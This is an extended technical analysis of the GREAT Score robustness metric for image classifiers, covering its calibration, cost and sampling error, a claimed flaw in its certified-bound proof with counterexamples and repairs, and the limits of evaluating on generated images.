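A neural network's raw outputs can be any real numbers, so the evaluator has to convert them to the range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues do this by applying the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to each raw output s separately. On ImageNet, they apply the softmax, which raises e to the power of each raw output and divides the results by their sum, so the scores of all classes add up to 1.

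They switched because the sigmoid would make the score degenerate with a thousand classes. They don't elaborate, but the problem is probably that the sigmoid treats each class separately. One of the 999 other classes may well also have a value close to 1, which leaves almost no margin even if the raw outputs are far apart.

The two functions can give very different scores. Suppose a network has two classes, with raw outputs of 6 and 4. The sigmoid turns these into 0.998 and 0.982, for a local score of 0.02, while the softmax gives 0.881 and 0.119, for a local score of 0.95. Suppose another network's raw outputs are lower by 5 on every image. It makes the same decisions and has the same minimal perturbations. Its softmax score is still 0.95, but its sigmoid score rises to 0.58. GREAT Scores for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore not on the same scale, and a sigmoid score depends partly on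 the overall level of the raw outputs, which does not affect robustness.

In the simplest form of temperature calibration, the evaluator divides the raw outputs by a chosen number T, the temperature, before converting them. With two classes, raw outputs of 2 and 0, and the softmax, the local score is 0.58 at T = 2, 0.95 at T = 1 and 1.21 at T = 0.5. The classifier's answers and minimal perturbations are the same in all three cases. As T approaches zero, the softmax shifts all the weight to the top class, so the local score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.253, and the GREAT Score approaches 1.253 times the clean accuracy on the generated images. As T grows, the score falls towards zero.

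Li and colleagues choose one temperature for a whole group of models. They run the CW attack on every generated image for every model and record the length of the perturbations it finds. They then try all temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 and keep the one at which the ranking by GREAT Score has the highest Spearman correlation with the ranking by CW perturbation. They test four output layers this way and choose the one that gives the best agreement, a sigmoid followed by a softmax with a temperature.

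Calibration raises the scores of the 17 CIFAR-10 models in the study from a range of 0.112–0.583 to a range of 0.909–1.216. With ten classes and this output layer, a mean of 1.216 is possible only if T is below about 0.18. GREAT Scores from different sources are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same output layer and temperature.

The method also needs several models to rank, so an auditor with a single model can't calibrate its score this way. And it requires the attacks that the GREAT Score is meant to avoid. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), a later extension, avoids them by choosing the temperature at which the scores correlate best with the models' clean accuracies. It stores each network's raw outputs and uses them to recompute the scores for every candidate temperature, without running the network again.

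### Access and cost

The uncalibrated score requires only the classifier's confidence in each class, not its parameters, gradients or training data. Once a suitable generator exists, no real images are needed either. An evaluator can therefore score a commercial service through its public interface if the service returns confidences and not just a label.

Many classifiers return only softmax probabilities, which prevents a direct comparison with the published CIFAR-10 scores. The logarithms of these probabilities give the raw outputs only up to an unknown constant, which can differ from image to image. This constant does not affect a softmax score at any temperature, but the evaluator needs it to compute the sigmoid score that Li and colleagues use for CIFAR-10.

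Computing the GREAT Score requires one forward pass per image, a single run of the network from input to output. On a GTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, Li and colleagues measured between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per image for the 17 CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds per image on the same 500 generated images. For the RobustBench model with a robust accuracy of 82.32%, the total for all 500 images is 19 seconds for the GREAT Score and almost eight and a half hours for AutoAttack.

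Li and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of around 800 to 2,000 times. Their timings give ratios between about 450 and 1,800, with the smallest gains on the smaller networks. These ratios exclude the time needed to train the generator, which they assume is available off the shelf, and the time needed to run the CW attacks for calibration.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images. In a separate test with ResNet50, a medium-sized network, 500 images took 3.3 seconds and 2,000 took 13.0 seconds. The larger ResNet152 took 36.6 seconds for 2,000 images. The score is quick to compute because it doesn't require searching for adversarial examples.

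### How many images are enough

A second sample of 500 images would give a slightly different score. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about the size of this error. If the number of images n is at least

32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²,

where e is about 2.718, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample mean is within ε of the mean over all the images that the generator could produce. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the numerator is about 321. With 500 images, ε is therefore √(321/500), or about 0.80.

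That is a very weak guarantee for a quantity between 0 and 1.253, and the actual guarantee is weaker still. The proof leaves out the factor √(π/2) "for simplicity", so it applies to the mean margin, not to the score. Restoring the factor raises the error to about 1.00. For a model with a score of 0.507, an interval extending that far on either side covers every possible score. Li and colleagues cite this theorem in their paper's checklist to answer the question about error bars.

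The weakness comes from the choice of inequality. The proof first observes that replacing one image changes the mean margin by at most 1/n. It then applies a general result that also covers quantities with no upper limit, and which has large constants as a consequence. Margins between 0 and 1 don't need that generality. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for averages of bounded quantities, states that the probability of an error of ε or more is at most

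2 · exp(−2nε² / (π/2))

for the score itself. Shah and colleagues use it in this form to bound the error in the mean score of each class. *gRoMA* (2023), which averages a different local robustness score over sampled images, also uses Hoeffding's inequality for its error bound. These are the results at 95% confidence:

| | Theorem, mean margin | Theorem, with the factor restored | Hoeffding, GREAT Score |
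|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed error with 500 images | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.076 |
| Images needed for an error of 0.05 | 128,000 | 202,000 | 1,160 |

Even an error of 0.076 is large compared with the differences between models. When the 17 CIFAR-10 models are ranked by GREAT Score, adjacent models differ by at most 0.094, and the closest two score 0.124 and 0.128. On ImageNet, two of the five models score 0.273 and 0.275. With a margin of 0.076 on either side of each score, the intervals of all adjacent models overlap in both rankings, except for one ImageNet pair whose scores differ by 0.168.

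Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread of scores, so the typical error should be smaller than its bound. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for one model with different numbers of images and describe the results as quite stable from 500 images upwards. They also scored the 17 models on 500 real CIFAR-10 test images, and Shah and colleagues published scores for the same models, apparently computed on all 10,000 test images. The two sets of scores differ by 0.004 on average and by 0.010 at most, which gives a rough idea of the size of the error. This is encouraging, but all 17 models were scored on the same 500 images, so the comparison covers only one sample of images rather than 17 independent ones.

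Testing all models on the same images also makes comparisons more precise. An image that is easy for one model is usually easy for the others, so a sample with too many easy images raises all the scores together and affects their differences less. If two models' local scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.019 with separate samples of 500 images. With a shared sample of 500 and a correlation of 0.9 between the models' local scores, it is 0.006. An evaluator can estimate this error from the spread of the per-image differences in local score. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't capture this benefit, because it uses only the range of the differences and not their spread.

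In this example, a gap of 0.004 would still be smaller than the standard error. The two models with scores of 0.124 and 0.128 swap ranks on the 500 real test images, where they score 0.109 and 0.106 respectively. The swap may be due as much to the change of data as to sampling error.

More images would settle which of these two models scores higher, at least on the generator's images. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 724,000 images to bring the error in each score down to 0.002. At the published speeds, that would take about seven hours for the slower model, which is less than AutoAttack needs for 500 images on the same model. The method is fast enough to use far more than 500 images.

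### From CLEVER to the GREAT Score

The GREAT Score grew out of CLEVER, a 2018 method that divides a margin by an estimated local Lipschitz constant. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research co-authored both papers. The CLEVER paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates the constant for one image and one rival class from 500 batches of 1,024 random points near the image. The evaluator keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch, fits a distribution to these 500 maxima, and uses its upper end as the constant. This requires 512,000 gradient calculations for each rival class, while a local GREAT Score requires one forward pass.

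CLEVER scores are sometimes too high. In one test on 100 ImageNet images, the CW attack targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The attack succeeded with an L2 perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score for 25% of the images on Inception-v3 and 4% on each of two other networks.

CLEVER also depends on usable gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, adapted it to networks whose first step has no usable gradient by replacing that step with a differentiable approximation. The GREAT Score avoids both the gradients and the estimation by using the fixed constant 0.80.

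The CLEVER paper already compared networks by their average score over test images. The GREAT Score adds the fixed constant and the generator. Li and colleagues first presented these in a 2022 workshop paper, with the same definition, local score and sampling theorem as the 2024 paper. The workshop version used only GANs, compared the models mostly within groups that shared a training method, and reported uncalibrated scores in its main tables. The 2024 paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, added a diffusion model, temperature calibration and tests of commercial face-analysis services.

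The scores of 14 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models are identical in the 2022 and 2024 versions. The other three changed by between 0.029 and 0.060, which is more than most of the gaps between neighbouring models. The CW attack results changed much more. The average perturbation the attack found was between 0.55 and 0.65 for every model in 2022, with 100 steps per image, and between 1.08 and 1.94 in 2024, with 200 smaller steps. The models' robust accuracies on the generated images are the same in both versions, so the images probably are too. If the attack succeeded on every image, both averages for a model are upper bounds on the same mean minimal perturbation, and the lower 2022 figures are tighter.

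## Does the proof of a certified bound hold?

The GREAT Score uses 0.80 as the Lipschitz constant of every classifier, although a certificate needs a constant that holds for the classifier being tested. Li and colleagues justify this fixed value with a theorem, and their claim that the score is certified depends on that theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 covers any classifier whose class scores lie between 0 and 1, and any generator G whose latent code z comes from a standard normal distribution. It states that

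E[g(G(z))] ≤ E[Δ_min(G(z))],

where g is the local score and Δ_min the minimal perturbation in the L2 norm. In words, the expected GREAT Score is at most the mean minimal perturbation over the generator's images. The theorem sets no limit on how steeply the classifier's scores may change from one image to the next.

The proof has three parts. The first is the certificate from the CLEVER paper, a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The certificate is correct, but the constant must bound how fast the classifier's scores change as the pixels change.

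The second part is a lemma about averaging over noise. Take any function h with values between 0 and 1, even one that jumps abruptly. Replace its value at each point x by its average over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ:

H(x) = E[h(x + ε)].

The lemma is that H has a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 1. When x moves a short way, the cloud of noisy points around it moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the average of h over each cannot differ much. Stein's lemma, a 1981 result in statistics, gives the slope of H in a direction u of length 1 as E[(u·ε) h(x + ε)]/σ². Since h is never larger than 1, the slope is at most E|u·ε|/σ², which equals √(2/π)/σ.

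The third part applies the lemma to generated images. Let m be the clipped margin, which is the confidence margin with negative values set to zero. For a random code z, the mean of m(G(z)) is the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues conclude that for any change δ to the image,

|E[m(G(z) + δ)] − E[m(G(z))]| ≤ √(2/π) · ‖δ‖.

If this were true, the mean margin would stay above zero for every perturbation δ shorter than √(π/2) · E[m(G(z))], which is the expected GREAT Score. A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on an image reduces the margin on that image to zero. The proof therefore concludes that no minimal perturbation can be smaller than the score.

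### Noise on the code, perturbation on the image

The inequality does not follow from the lemma. The lemma limits what happens when the input that carries the noise moves, and here that input is the latent code. What it establishes is

|E[m(G(z + u))] − E[m(G(z))]| ≤ √(2/π) · ‖u‖

for a shift u of the code. An attacker doesn't shift the code. The attacker adds δ to the finished image, after the generator has done its work.

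Shifting the code of a truck picture produces another picture that the generator could have made, perhaps a truck of a slightly different colour, whereas adding δ to the pixels keeps the same truck and usually gives an image that the generator would never produce. The two operations would be the same for a generator that added its code to a fixed picture, but that generator would produce only noisy copies of the picture.

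An earlier version of the proof had a different mismatch. In 2023, Li and colleagues applied the lemma to the margin as a function of the image, with the Gaussian noise added to the pixels. The lemma limits the effect of δ on that average, but the average is over noisy copies of an image, while the GREAT Score averages over generated images. The 2024 version puts the generator inside the average, which gives the right quantity, but the next line still adds δ to the pixels.

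### One shared perturbation, many separate ones

Even if the inequality were true, it would not prove the theorem, because it adds the same δ to every image. True global robustness is the mean of each image's own minimal perturbation, and an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image.

In a hypothetical example, a generator produces 1,000 very different images, each equally often. The classifier is almost certain of the right answer on all of them, but each image has one weak pixel value. The classifier gets image 1 wrong if its first pixel value falls by 0.05, image 2 wrong if its second falls by 0.05, and so on. No other change within the relevant distance alters its answer. The minimal perturbation is therefore 0.05 for every image, and so is the mean.

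A shared change has to lower all 1,000 pixel values to defeat the classifier on every image, so its length is 0.05 · √1000, or 1.58. A change that lowers only 100 of them has length 0.5 and reduces the mean margin by 0.1, less than the 0.4 that the inequality allows. The inequality holds for every shared change in this example, but the expected GREAT Score is about 1.25, 25 times the mean minimal perturbation.

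The proof's last step also wrongly states that the minimal perturbation of every generated image is at least √(π/2) times the mean margin. A misclassified image has a minimal perturbation of zero by definition, so even one such image makes the statement false whenever the mean margin is positive.

A bound on a mean cannot certify any single image. Li and colleagues also write that "for every generated sample, our local estimate gives a certified radius", but their proof contains no argument for this stronger claim, because it takes the Gaussian average over all the images at once.

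### A counterexample with one pixel

A classifier with a single input shows that both claims are false. The image is one pixel with a value x between 0 and 1. Given class 1, the generator always returns 0.55, and given class 2 it always returns 0.45. The classifier's score for class 1 is

sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)),

and its score for class 2 is 1 minus that. The number k sets how steeply the scores change. Whatever its value, the classifier answers "class 1" above 0.5 and "class 2" below, so it gets both images right and both have a minimal perturbation of 0.05.

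| Steepness k | Score for class 1 at x = 0.55 | Margin | Local score | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.245 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 1.24 | 0.05 |

By symmetry, the local score is the same for both images, so the GREAT Score equals it. At k = 100, the score is 25 times too high and larger than the pixel's entire range.

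The example also shows which line of the proof fails. The generator ignores its latent code, so shifting the code has no effect and the lemma holds trivially. With k = 100, subtracting 0.06 from the pixel moves the class 1 image to 0.49, which the classifier gets wrong, and the class 2 image to 0.39, which it still gets right. The mean clipped margin falls from 0.99 to 0.50, but the inequality allows a fall of only 0.80 · 0.06, or about 0.05.

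The local score is valid in this example only while k is below about 1.6. The margin changes by at most k/2 per unit of x, and k/2 reaches 0.80 at that point. In general, the local score is a certificate if 0.80 is a Lipschitz constant for the differences between the classifier's scores, but the method does not check whether it is.

### Sharper outputs, higher scores

Raising k sharpens the outputs just as lowering the temperature does. The owner of any classifier can sharpen them completely by reporting 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others. These scores satisfy the theorem's conditions, since the lemma allows discontinuous functions, and they bring the GREAT Score to its limit of 1.253 times the clean accuracy on the generated images.

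The sharpened classifier has the same minimal perturbations as the original, so if the theorem were correct, it would imply that every classifier's mean minimal perturbation is at least 1.253 times its clean accuracy. Two classifiers with equal accuracy would then have the same guarantee, even if only one had been designed for robustness.

The undefended network on RobustBench shows how wrong this is. It classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its implied lower bound on the mean minimal perturbation is 1.19. But its robust accuracy at an L2 size of 0.5 is zero, so AutoAttack found a successful change of at most 0.5 for every image the network had classified correctly. The mean minimal perturbation is therefore at most 0.5. The theorem applies to these real photographs because it allows any generator, including one that uses its latent code to pick a test image at random.

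This makes it possible to inflate a score substantially, whether deliberately or by accident. A model's owner can sharpen the outputs, and users who see only the predicted label will not notice. Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Two of the 17 CIFAR-10 models in the study, Gowal and Gowal_extra, come from the same research project and differ in whether they used extra training data. Gowal_extra's average CW perturbation is only 6% larger than Gowal's (1.324 against 1.253), but its uncalibrated GREAT Score is more than four times as large (0.534 against 0.124).

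Calibration is a mild form of the same operation. It raises the score of the Rebuffi_extra model from 0.507 to 1.216, which Li and colleagues describe as tightening the gap to the CW results. If the proof were sound, a higher lower bound would be a better one, but every temperature would also give a valid bound, so an evaluator could choose the lowest temperature. The calibrated scores stay below the CW results because the temperature selected by the ranking criterion happened to be high enough.

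### Checking the implied bound against the paper's own attacks

The CW results in the 2024 paper allow another test. If the attack succeeded on every image, no valid lower bound can exceed the attack's average perturbation. The implied bound exceeds this average for the Engstrom model (1.084) if clean accuracy on the generated images is above 86.5%, and for the Ding model (1.095) if it is above 87.4%.

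Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on the generated images, but RobustBench lists it for the test set. These are the four models with the shortest CW perturbations:

| Model | Clean accuracy, test set | Implied bound | Average CW perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 90.83% | 1.138 | 1.084 |
| Ding2020MMA | 88.02% | 1.103 | 1.095 |
| Rice2020Overfitting | 88.67% | 1.111 | 1.097 |
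| Rony2019Decoupling | 89.05% | 1.116 | 1.165 |

The implied bound is too high for the first three models. The excess is clear for Engstrom but tiny for the other two, where a slightly lower accuracy on the generated images would remove it. But accuracy on those images is probably higher, because they seem easier. Against AutoAttack, the Engstrom model keeps 82.20% accuracy on the generated images and 69.24% on the test set, while the Ding model keeps 77.60% and 66.09%.

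The comparison also depends on how the CW average treats images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, which the paper does not explain. If they count as zero, the table needs no change. If they are left out, the mean over all images is the reported average times the clean accuracy. Clean accuracy then cancels from both sides of the comparison, and the implied bound is too high for any model whose reported average is clearly below 1.253, which includes all four models in the table.

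A second test doesn't use clean accuracies. The constant in the lemma is twice as large as necessary for a function between 0 and 1. Subtracting one half from such a function doesn't change its slope, and the result has an absolute value of at most one half, so the smoothed function changes by at most 0.40 per unit when σ = 1. The clipped margin lies between 0 and 1, so with this sharper constant and no other change, the same proof would certify twice the GREAT Score.

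Doubling the calibrated scores gives values between 1.818 and 2.432. For all 17 models, the doubled score is higher than the average CW perturbation. Rebuffi_extra has a doubled score of 2.432 and an average perturbation of 1.859, while Ding has 1.818 and 1.095. The contradiction holds under either way of counting misclassified images, but it assumes that the attack always succeeded, and the paper gives no success rates.

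If the attack in the 2022 workshop version also succeeded on every image, its shorter perturbations show that all 17 calibrated scores are too high even without doubling. But that attack took fewer steps and may often have failed. The evidence from the counterexample and the undefended network doesn't depend on how well the CW attack worked.

### Why the published scores stayed below the attacks

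In the comparisons that Li and colleagues report, the scores never exceed the attack results. For the Rebuffi_extra model, the local score was below the CW perturbation on all 20 generated images they drew at random. The GREAT Score was below the average CW perturbation for all 17 models, before and after calibration. They also plotted, for perturbation sizes from 0 to 1, the share of 500 images with a local score above that size. This curve followed a similar trend to AutoAttack's robust accuracy but was more conservative.

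These results can't confirm a lower bound, because a score can be below the perturbation the CW attack finds and still exceed the minimal perturbation. A failure of the bound would be visible only on inputs where the classifier is confident and the attack finds a small perturbation.

The choice of models makes such cases rare. Li and colleagues included only models with a robust accuracy above zero, which excludes the undefended network. The remaining models come from work on robustness, and most used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. This training keeps the network's scores fairly steady around each image and tends to make the network less confident than its accuracy would justify. Such a model combines small margins with large minimal perturbations, which keeps a local score below an attack result.

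The published averages fit this explanation. Dividing a model's mean margin by its average CW perturbation gives a rough measure of how fast the margin shrinks on the way to the decision boundary. For the 17 models, without calibration, this rate is between 0.07 and 0.35 per unit of L2 distance. The assumed rate of 0.80 was therefore conservative for these models on average, but these results cover only one choice of output layer and don't guarantee the same for other networks.

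The test was also easy to pass for most of the models. If 80% of images have a minimal perturbation above 0.5, the mean is above 0.4, whatever the values for the other images. By this reasoning, AutoAttack's results on the generated images suggest that the mean minimal perturbation exceeds the uncalibrated score for 12 of the 17 models, so almost any score of that size would have passed for them. This is an estimate, because robust accuracy can overstate the true share of images above 0.5.

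Later work has accepted the guarantee. Shah and colleagues describe the local score as a certified lower bound for each image and infer that the mean score of each class is also a certified lower bound. They call the lowest class score "the certified robustness level guaranteed for every class" and propose that a model should pass a fairness audit only if this score reaches a chosen threshold. With fully sharpened outputs, each class's score is 1.253 times the accuracy on that class, so an undefended network that is accurate on every class could pass the audit.

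A search found no published reply that disputes the theorem. The objections and counterexamples here are original, so other researchers have not reviewed them, but readers can check the main ones by hand.

### Repairing the bound by adding noise to the pixels

The lemma does give a valid certificate if the noise is on the image. As in randomized smoothing, this means changing the classifier. Let the smoothed score of class k be

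F_k(x) = E[f_k(x + ε)],

where f_k is the original score and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest smoothed score.

The constant needs some care. To certify the answer, the evaluator has to limit how fast F_c − F_k can change, where c is the correct class and k a rival. This is the smoothed version of f_c − f_k, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the smaller constant for functions between 0 and 1 does not apply. The right constant is √(2/π)/σ, which gives

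certified radius = σ · √(π/2) · (F_c(x) − highest rival smoothed score at x),

or zero if the difference is negative. With σ = 1, this is the formula for the local score, with smoothed scores in place of the original ones.

In the one-pixel example with a very large k and σ = 0.25, the smoothed score for class 1 at x = 0.55 is Φ(0.05/0.25) = 0.579. The margin is 0.159 and the certified radius is 0.0497, just below the true value of 0.05. Sharpening no longer inflates the result because the noise smooths out the jump.

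The radius of Cohen and colleagues, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), is never smaller for a two-class majority vote. At p_A = 0.9 it is 1.28σ, while the formula above gives 1.00σ. The simpler formula has an advantage for averages, however. Because it is linear in the scores, an evaluator can bound the mean radius with a single noisy copy of each generated image:

1. Generate an image and add noise to it.
2. Run the original classifier on the noisy image and record the confidence margin, keeping negative values.
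3. Take the mean over all images and multiply it by σ · √(π/2).

The expected result cannot exceed the mean certified radius of the smoothed classifier, for two reasons. First, the highest rival score, averaged over the noise, is at least as large as the highest of the averaged rival scores, so the recorded margins are on average no larger than the smoothed ones. Second, the certified radius counts negative smoothed margins as zero, which never lowers the mean.

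Setting negative margins to zero for each noisy copy would break the bound. Suppose the classifier is certain of the right answer on half of an image's noisy copies and certain of a wrong one on the other half. The smoothed margin is zero, but setting the negative margins to zero before averaging would give a mean of 0.5.

This repair keeps much of the GREAT Score's appeal because it still needs one forward pass per image and no access to the network's parameters. With σ = 0.25 and 500 images, subtracting about 0.034 from the result gives a lower bound with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

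The main drawback, as with randomized smoothing, is that anyone who wants the protection has to run the network on many noisy copies of every input and average the scores. The networks on RobustBench and ordinary commercial services don't do this, so the bound would not apply to them as they stand.

The noise level also limits the certified radius. No image can have a radius above 1.253σ, which is 0.31 for σ = 0.25. A radius of 0.5, the perturbation size used by RobustBench, requires a σ of at least 0.4, even if the classifier assigns probability 1 to the right class on every noisy copy. At σ = 1, the value for which the GREAT Score's constant would be right, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range of a pixel. A network that was not trained on such noisy images will usually lose much of its accuracy on them.

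### Repairing the bound with a known Lipschitz constant

The other repair keeps the classifier unchanged and replaces 0.80 with a proven Lipschitz constant for the classifier's score differences. Each local score is then a certificate, and the mean of these scores over generated images is a valid lower bound on the mean minimal perturbation, apart from sampling error. The classifier's owner gains nothing by rescaling the raw outputs.

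In the one-pixel example, the constant for the difference between the two scores is k/2. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a certificate of 0.050 at k = 1 and 0.020 at k = 100. Both are valid, but the second is loose because, at k = 100, the sigmoid is steep near the boundary and almost flat at 0.55. The raw outputs before the sigmoid work better. Their difference is k(x − 0.5), which has constant k, so the certificate is exactly 0.05 for every k.

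This repair requires the network's parameters, so it can't be applied to a commercial service that returns only confidences. With a loose constant, such as the product of the layers' constants, the certified mean may also be close to zero even if the network is robust. Networks designed around such a constant, like those of Leino and colleagues, avoid this problem, but few of the models people want to compare are designed this way.

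## Generated images as a substitute for real data

Even if every local score were a valid certificate, the GREAT Score would describe a classifier's robustness only on the generator's images, while an evaluator usually wants to know how robust it is on real images.

### Missing, mislabelled and easy images

The generator may never produce some kinds of image. Suppose 90% of real images are typical, with a minimal perturbation of 1.0, and the other 10% are unusual, with a minimal perturbation of 0.2. The true mean is 0.92, but the mean is 1.0 if the generator produces only typical images. Unusual images tend to be harder to classify, so leaving them out usually raises the score.

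A generator may also produce an image of the wrong class. A classifier that identifies such an image correctly scores zero on it, so wrong labels lower the scores of accurate classifiers in particular. In the published CIFAR-10 results, one of the 17 models, Rebuffi_70_ddpm, gave the requested label on 90.6% of the 500 generated images even under AutoAttack, so at most 9.4% of the labels can be wrong, apart from cases where the classifier made the same mistake as the generator.

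Generated images may also be easier to classify than real ones, for example because the object is always centred on a plain background. This would raise the score. Since wrong labels lower it, the two errors can partly cancel, so a score close to the one on real images doesn't prove that the generator is accurate.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a generator that produces valid images of the requested class and approximates the real distribution well. They treat ambiguous labels as outside the method's scope. As evidence that their generators are good enough, they cite the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, and the rank correlation between the GREAT Score and RobustBench. The second argument is circular, because they use the same correlation as evidence that the GREAT Score works.

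### A bound on the difference in mean robustness

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, wanted to train robust classifiers on generated images and asked when the robustness would carry over to real ones. Their main theorem holds for any classifier, so it applies to evaluation too. It concerns the mean minimal perturbation, which is the quantity that Li and colleagues call true global robustness. If each class is equally common among real and generated images, then

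|mean minimal perturbation on real images − mean on generated images| ≤ W,

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

The Wasserstein distance for cats is the average distance between real and generated cat images when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. W is the mean of these distances over all classes, weighted by how common each class is. Missing images, wrong labels and overly easy images all increase W. For example, a generated dog labeled as a cat has to be paired with a real cat, which raises the average distance.

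The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated image lies 0.3 from its real partner, and a change of length 0.5 makes the classifier mislabel it. The changed image is at most 0.8 from the real image, and the classifier's prediction is wrong for the real image too, because both partners have the same label. The lengths of the partners' minimal perturbations therefore differ by at most the distance between the partners, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

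With such a bound, an evaluator could draw conclusions about real images from generated ones. If valid certificates had a mean of 0.6 on generated images and W were 0.1, the mean minimal perturbation on real images would be at least 0.5. An evaluator could not make this inference from the uncorrected GREAT Score, because it is not a valid lower bound.

Nobody can measure W for images, however. Sehwag and colleagues say that it is generally hard to calculate from samples, and they checked their theorem on samples from normal distributions in 128 dimensions instead, where a formula gives a closely related distance. A direct estimate from their image data would be poor. For seven CIFAR-10 generators, the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one was between 8.96 and 10.10, presumably in L2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. No pairing of generated and real images can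 have a smaller average distance than this, so the estimate of W would be about 9 or more, while a GREAT Score cannot exceed 1.253. Most of that distance probably comes from having too few images. Two separate sets of real photographs would also be far apart, since few photographs have a near-copy among 50,000 others.

Sehwag and colleagues therefore propose ARC as a substitute for W. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. If the two distributions are close, small perturbations can make the discriminator fail. ARC is the area between the curve of the discriminator's accuracy against perturbation size and the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. They prove that W is at least four times ARC if ARC is computed with the best possible discriminator.

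This is a lower bound on W, so a high ARC can show that a generator is poor. An evaluator needs an upper bound to guarantee that a generator is good, and a low ARC does not provide one. The discriminator also receives only the image, not its label, so a generator that labelled every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" could have an ARC of zero.

The theorem can't be improved without further assumptions. Sehwag and colleagues prove this by moving every real image the same fraction of the way towards the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. The mean minimal perturbation then falls by exactly W. Ordinary generators aren't tailored to one classifier in this way, so the actual difference may be much smaller than W. An evaluator who has some real images can mix them with the generated ones. If a share p of the images is real, the bound falls to (1 − p) · W.

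### A bound on the loss of certified accuracy

A 2026 result gives a similar bound for certified accuracy. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. They fit a normal distribution to each class of encoded images and classify a new image by which of these distributions suits it best. The encoded images only approximately follow the fitted distributions, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues ask how much this matters. Let P be the true distribution of encoded images and Q the fitted one. If the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, a standard measure of how poorly Q describes data drawn from P, is at most ε, then

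certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(ε/2).

An ε of 0.02 means a loss of at most 10 percentage points, and an ε of 0.5 means a loss of at most 50. When ε is 2 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

The proof treats the certified inputs as a fixed set. The probability of any set differs between P and Q by at most their total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1 and is at most √(ε/2). This argument does not depend on encoders or normal distributions, so it also applies to real and generated images with their labels. The same argument bounds differences in averages. Since local scores lie between 0 and 1.253, their means on real and generated images differ by at most 1.253 times the total variation distance.

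For images, this distance is close to its maximum. Given equal numbers of images from two distributions with total variation distance t, a discriminator's expected accuracy is at most (1 + t)/2. Sehwag and colleagues trained discriminators that, without an attacker, told real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones with 99.9% accuracy for StyleGAN, a GAN, and 98.3% for DDPM, a diffusion model. The distances are therefore at least about 0.998 and 0.966, so the bound allows the mean local scores to differ by almost the full range of 1.253.

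The differences that the discriminators use can be tiny. Very small perturbations make DDPM images almost impossible to distinguish from real ones. Total variation counts even the slightest detectable difference in full, whereas W counts only how far the pixels would have to move. W is therefore the more useful distance for robustness, but nobody can measure it.

Encoded images may be much closer to their fitted distributions than generated images are to real ones. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed Mardia's test, a statistical check for normality, but they don't report a KL divergence. Passing means only that the test found no clear departure from a normal distribution, and it doesn't give a value for ε.

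### The appeal to convergence theorems

Li and colleagues also argue that a GAN "can provably match" the data distribution. They cite two papers from 2021 that they say prove how fast a family of GANs approaches the true distribution under certain conditions.

This doesn't establish that the generators in their experiments are accurate. A convergence rate describes how the error shrinks as the training data grow, but the CIFAR-10 training set is fixed at 50,000 images. Li and colleagues don't check whether their generators meet the conditions, and they don't derive a distance for any of them. The theorems, as they describe them, also don't cover the diffusion model. The discriminator results are direct evidence that a trained StyleGAN does not exactly match the distribution of CIFAR-10 images.

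### Choosing a generator by Inception Score

To compute the Inception Score, an evaluator runs a standard image classifier on the generated images. The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and its answers are spread over many classes. As a formula, it is

exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]),

where p(y|x) is the classifier's output for image x and p(y) is the average output over all images. If the classifier had ten classes, was certain about every image and chose each class equally often, the score would be 10, the maximum for ten classes.

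The Inception Score doesn't use any real images, so a generator that had memorised one clear picture per class could reach the maximum while missing almost everything else. It doesn't use the requested labels either, so a generator that always swapped cats and dogs would not score lower. Images that are easy to classify score higher because the score rises with the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues chose the GAN with the highest Inception Score for each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 was StyleGAN2, with a score of 10.477.

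The GREAT Score paper tests this choice by computing GREAT Scores on CIFAR-10 with images from five GANs and DDPM. Generators with higher Inception Scores gave model rankings that agreed better with RobustBench. The paper shows these results in a chart but doesn't list the correlations. The experiment suggests that very poor generators distort the ranking. However, it covers only six generators, tests the order of the models but not the level of their scores, and doesn't include real images for comparison.

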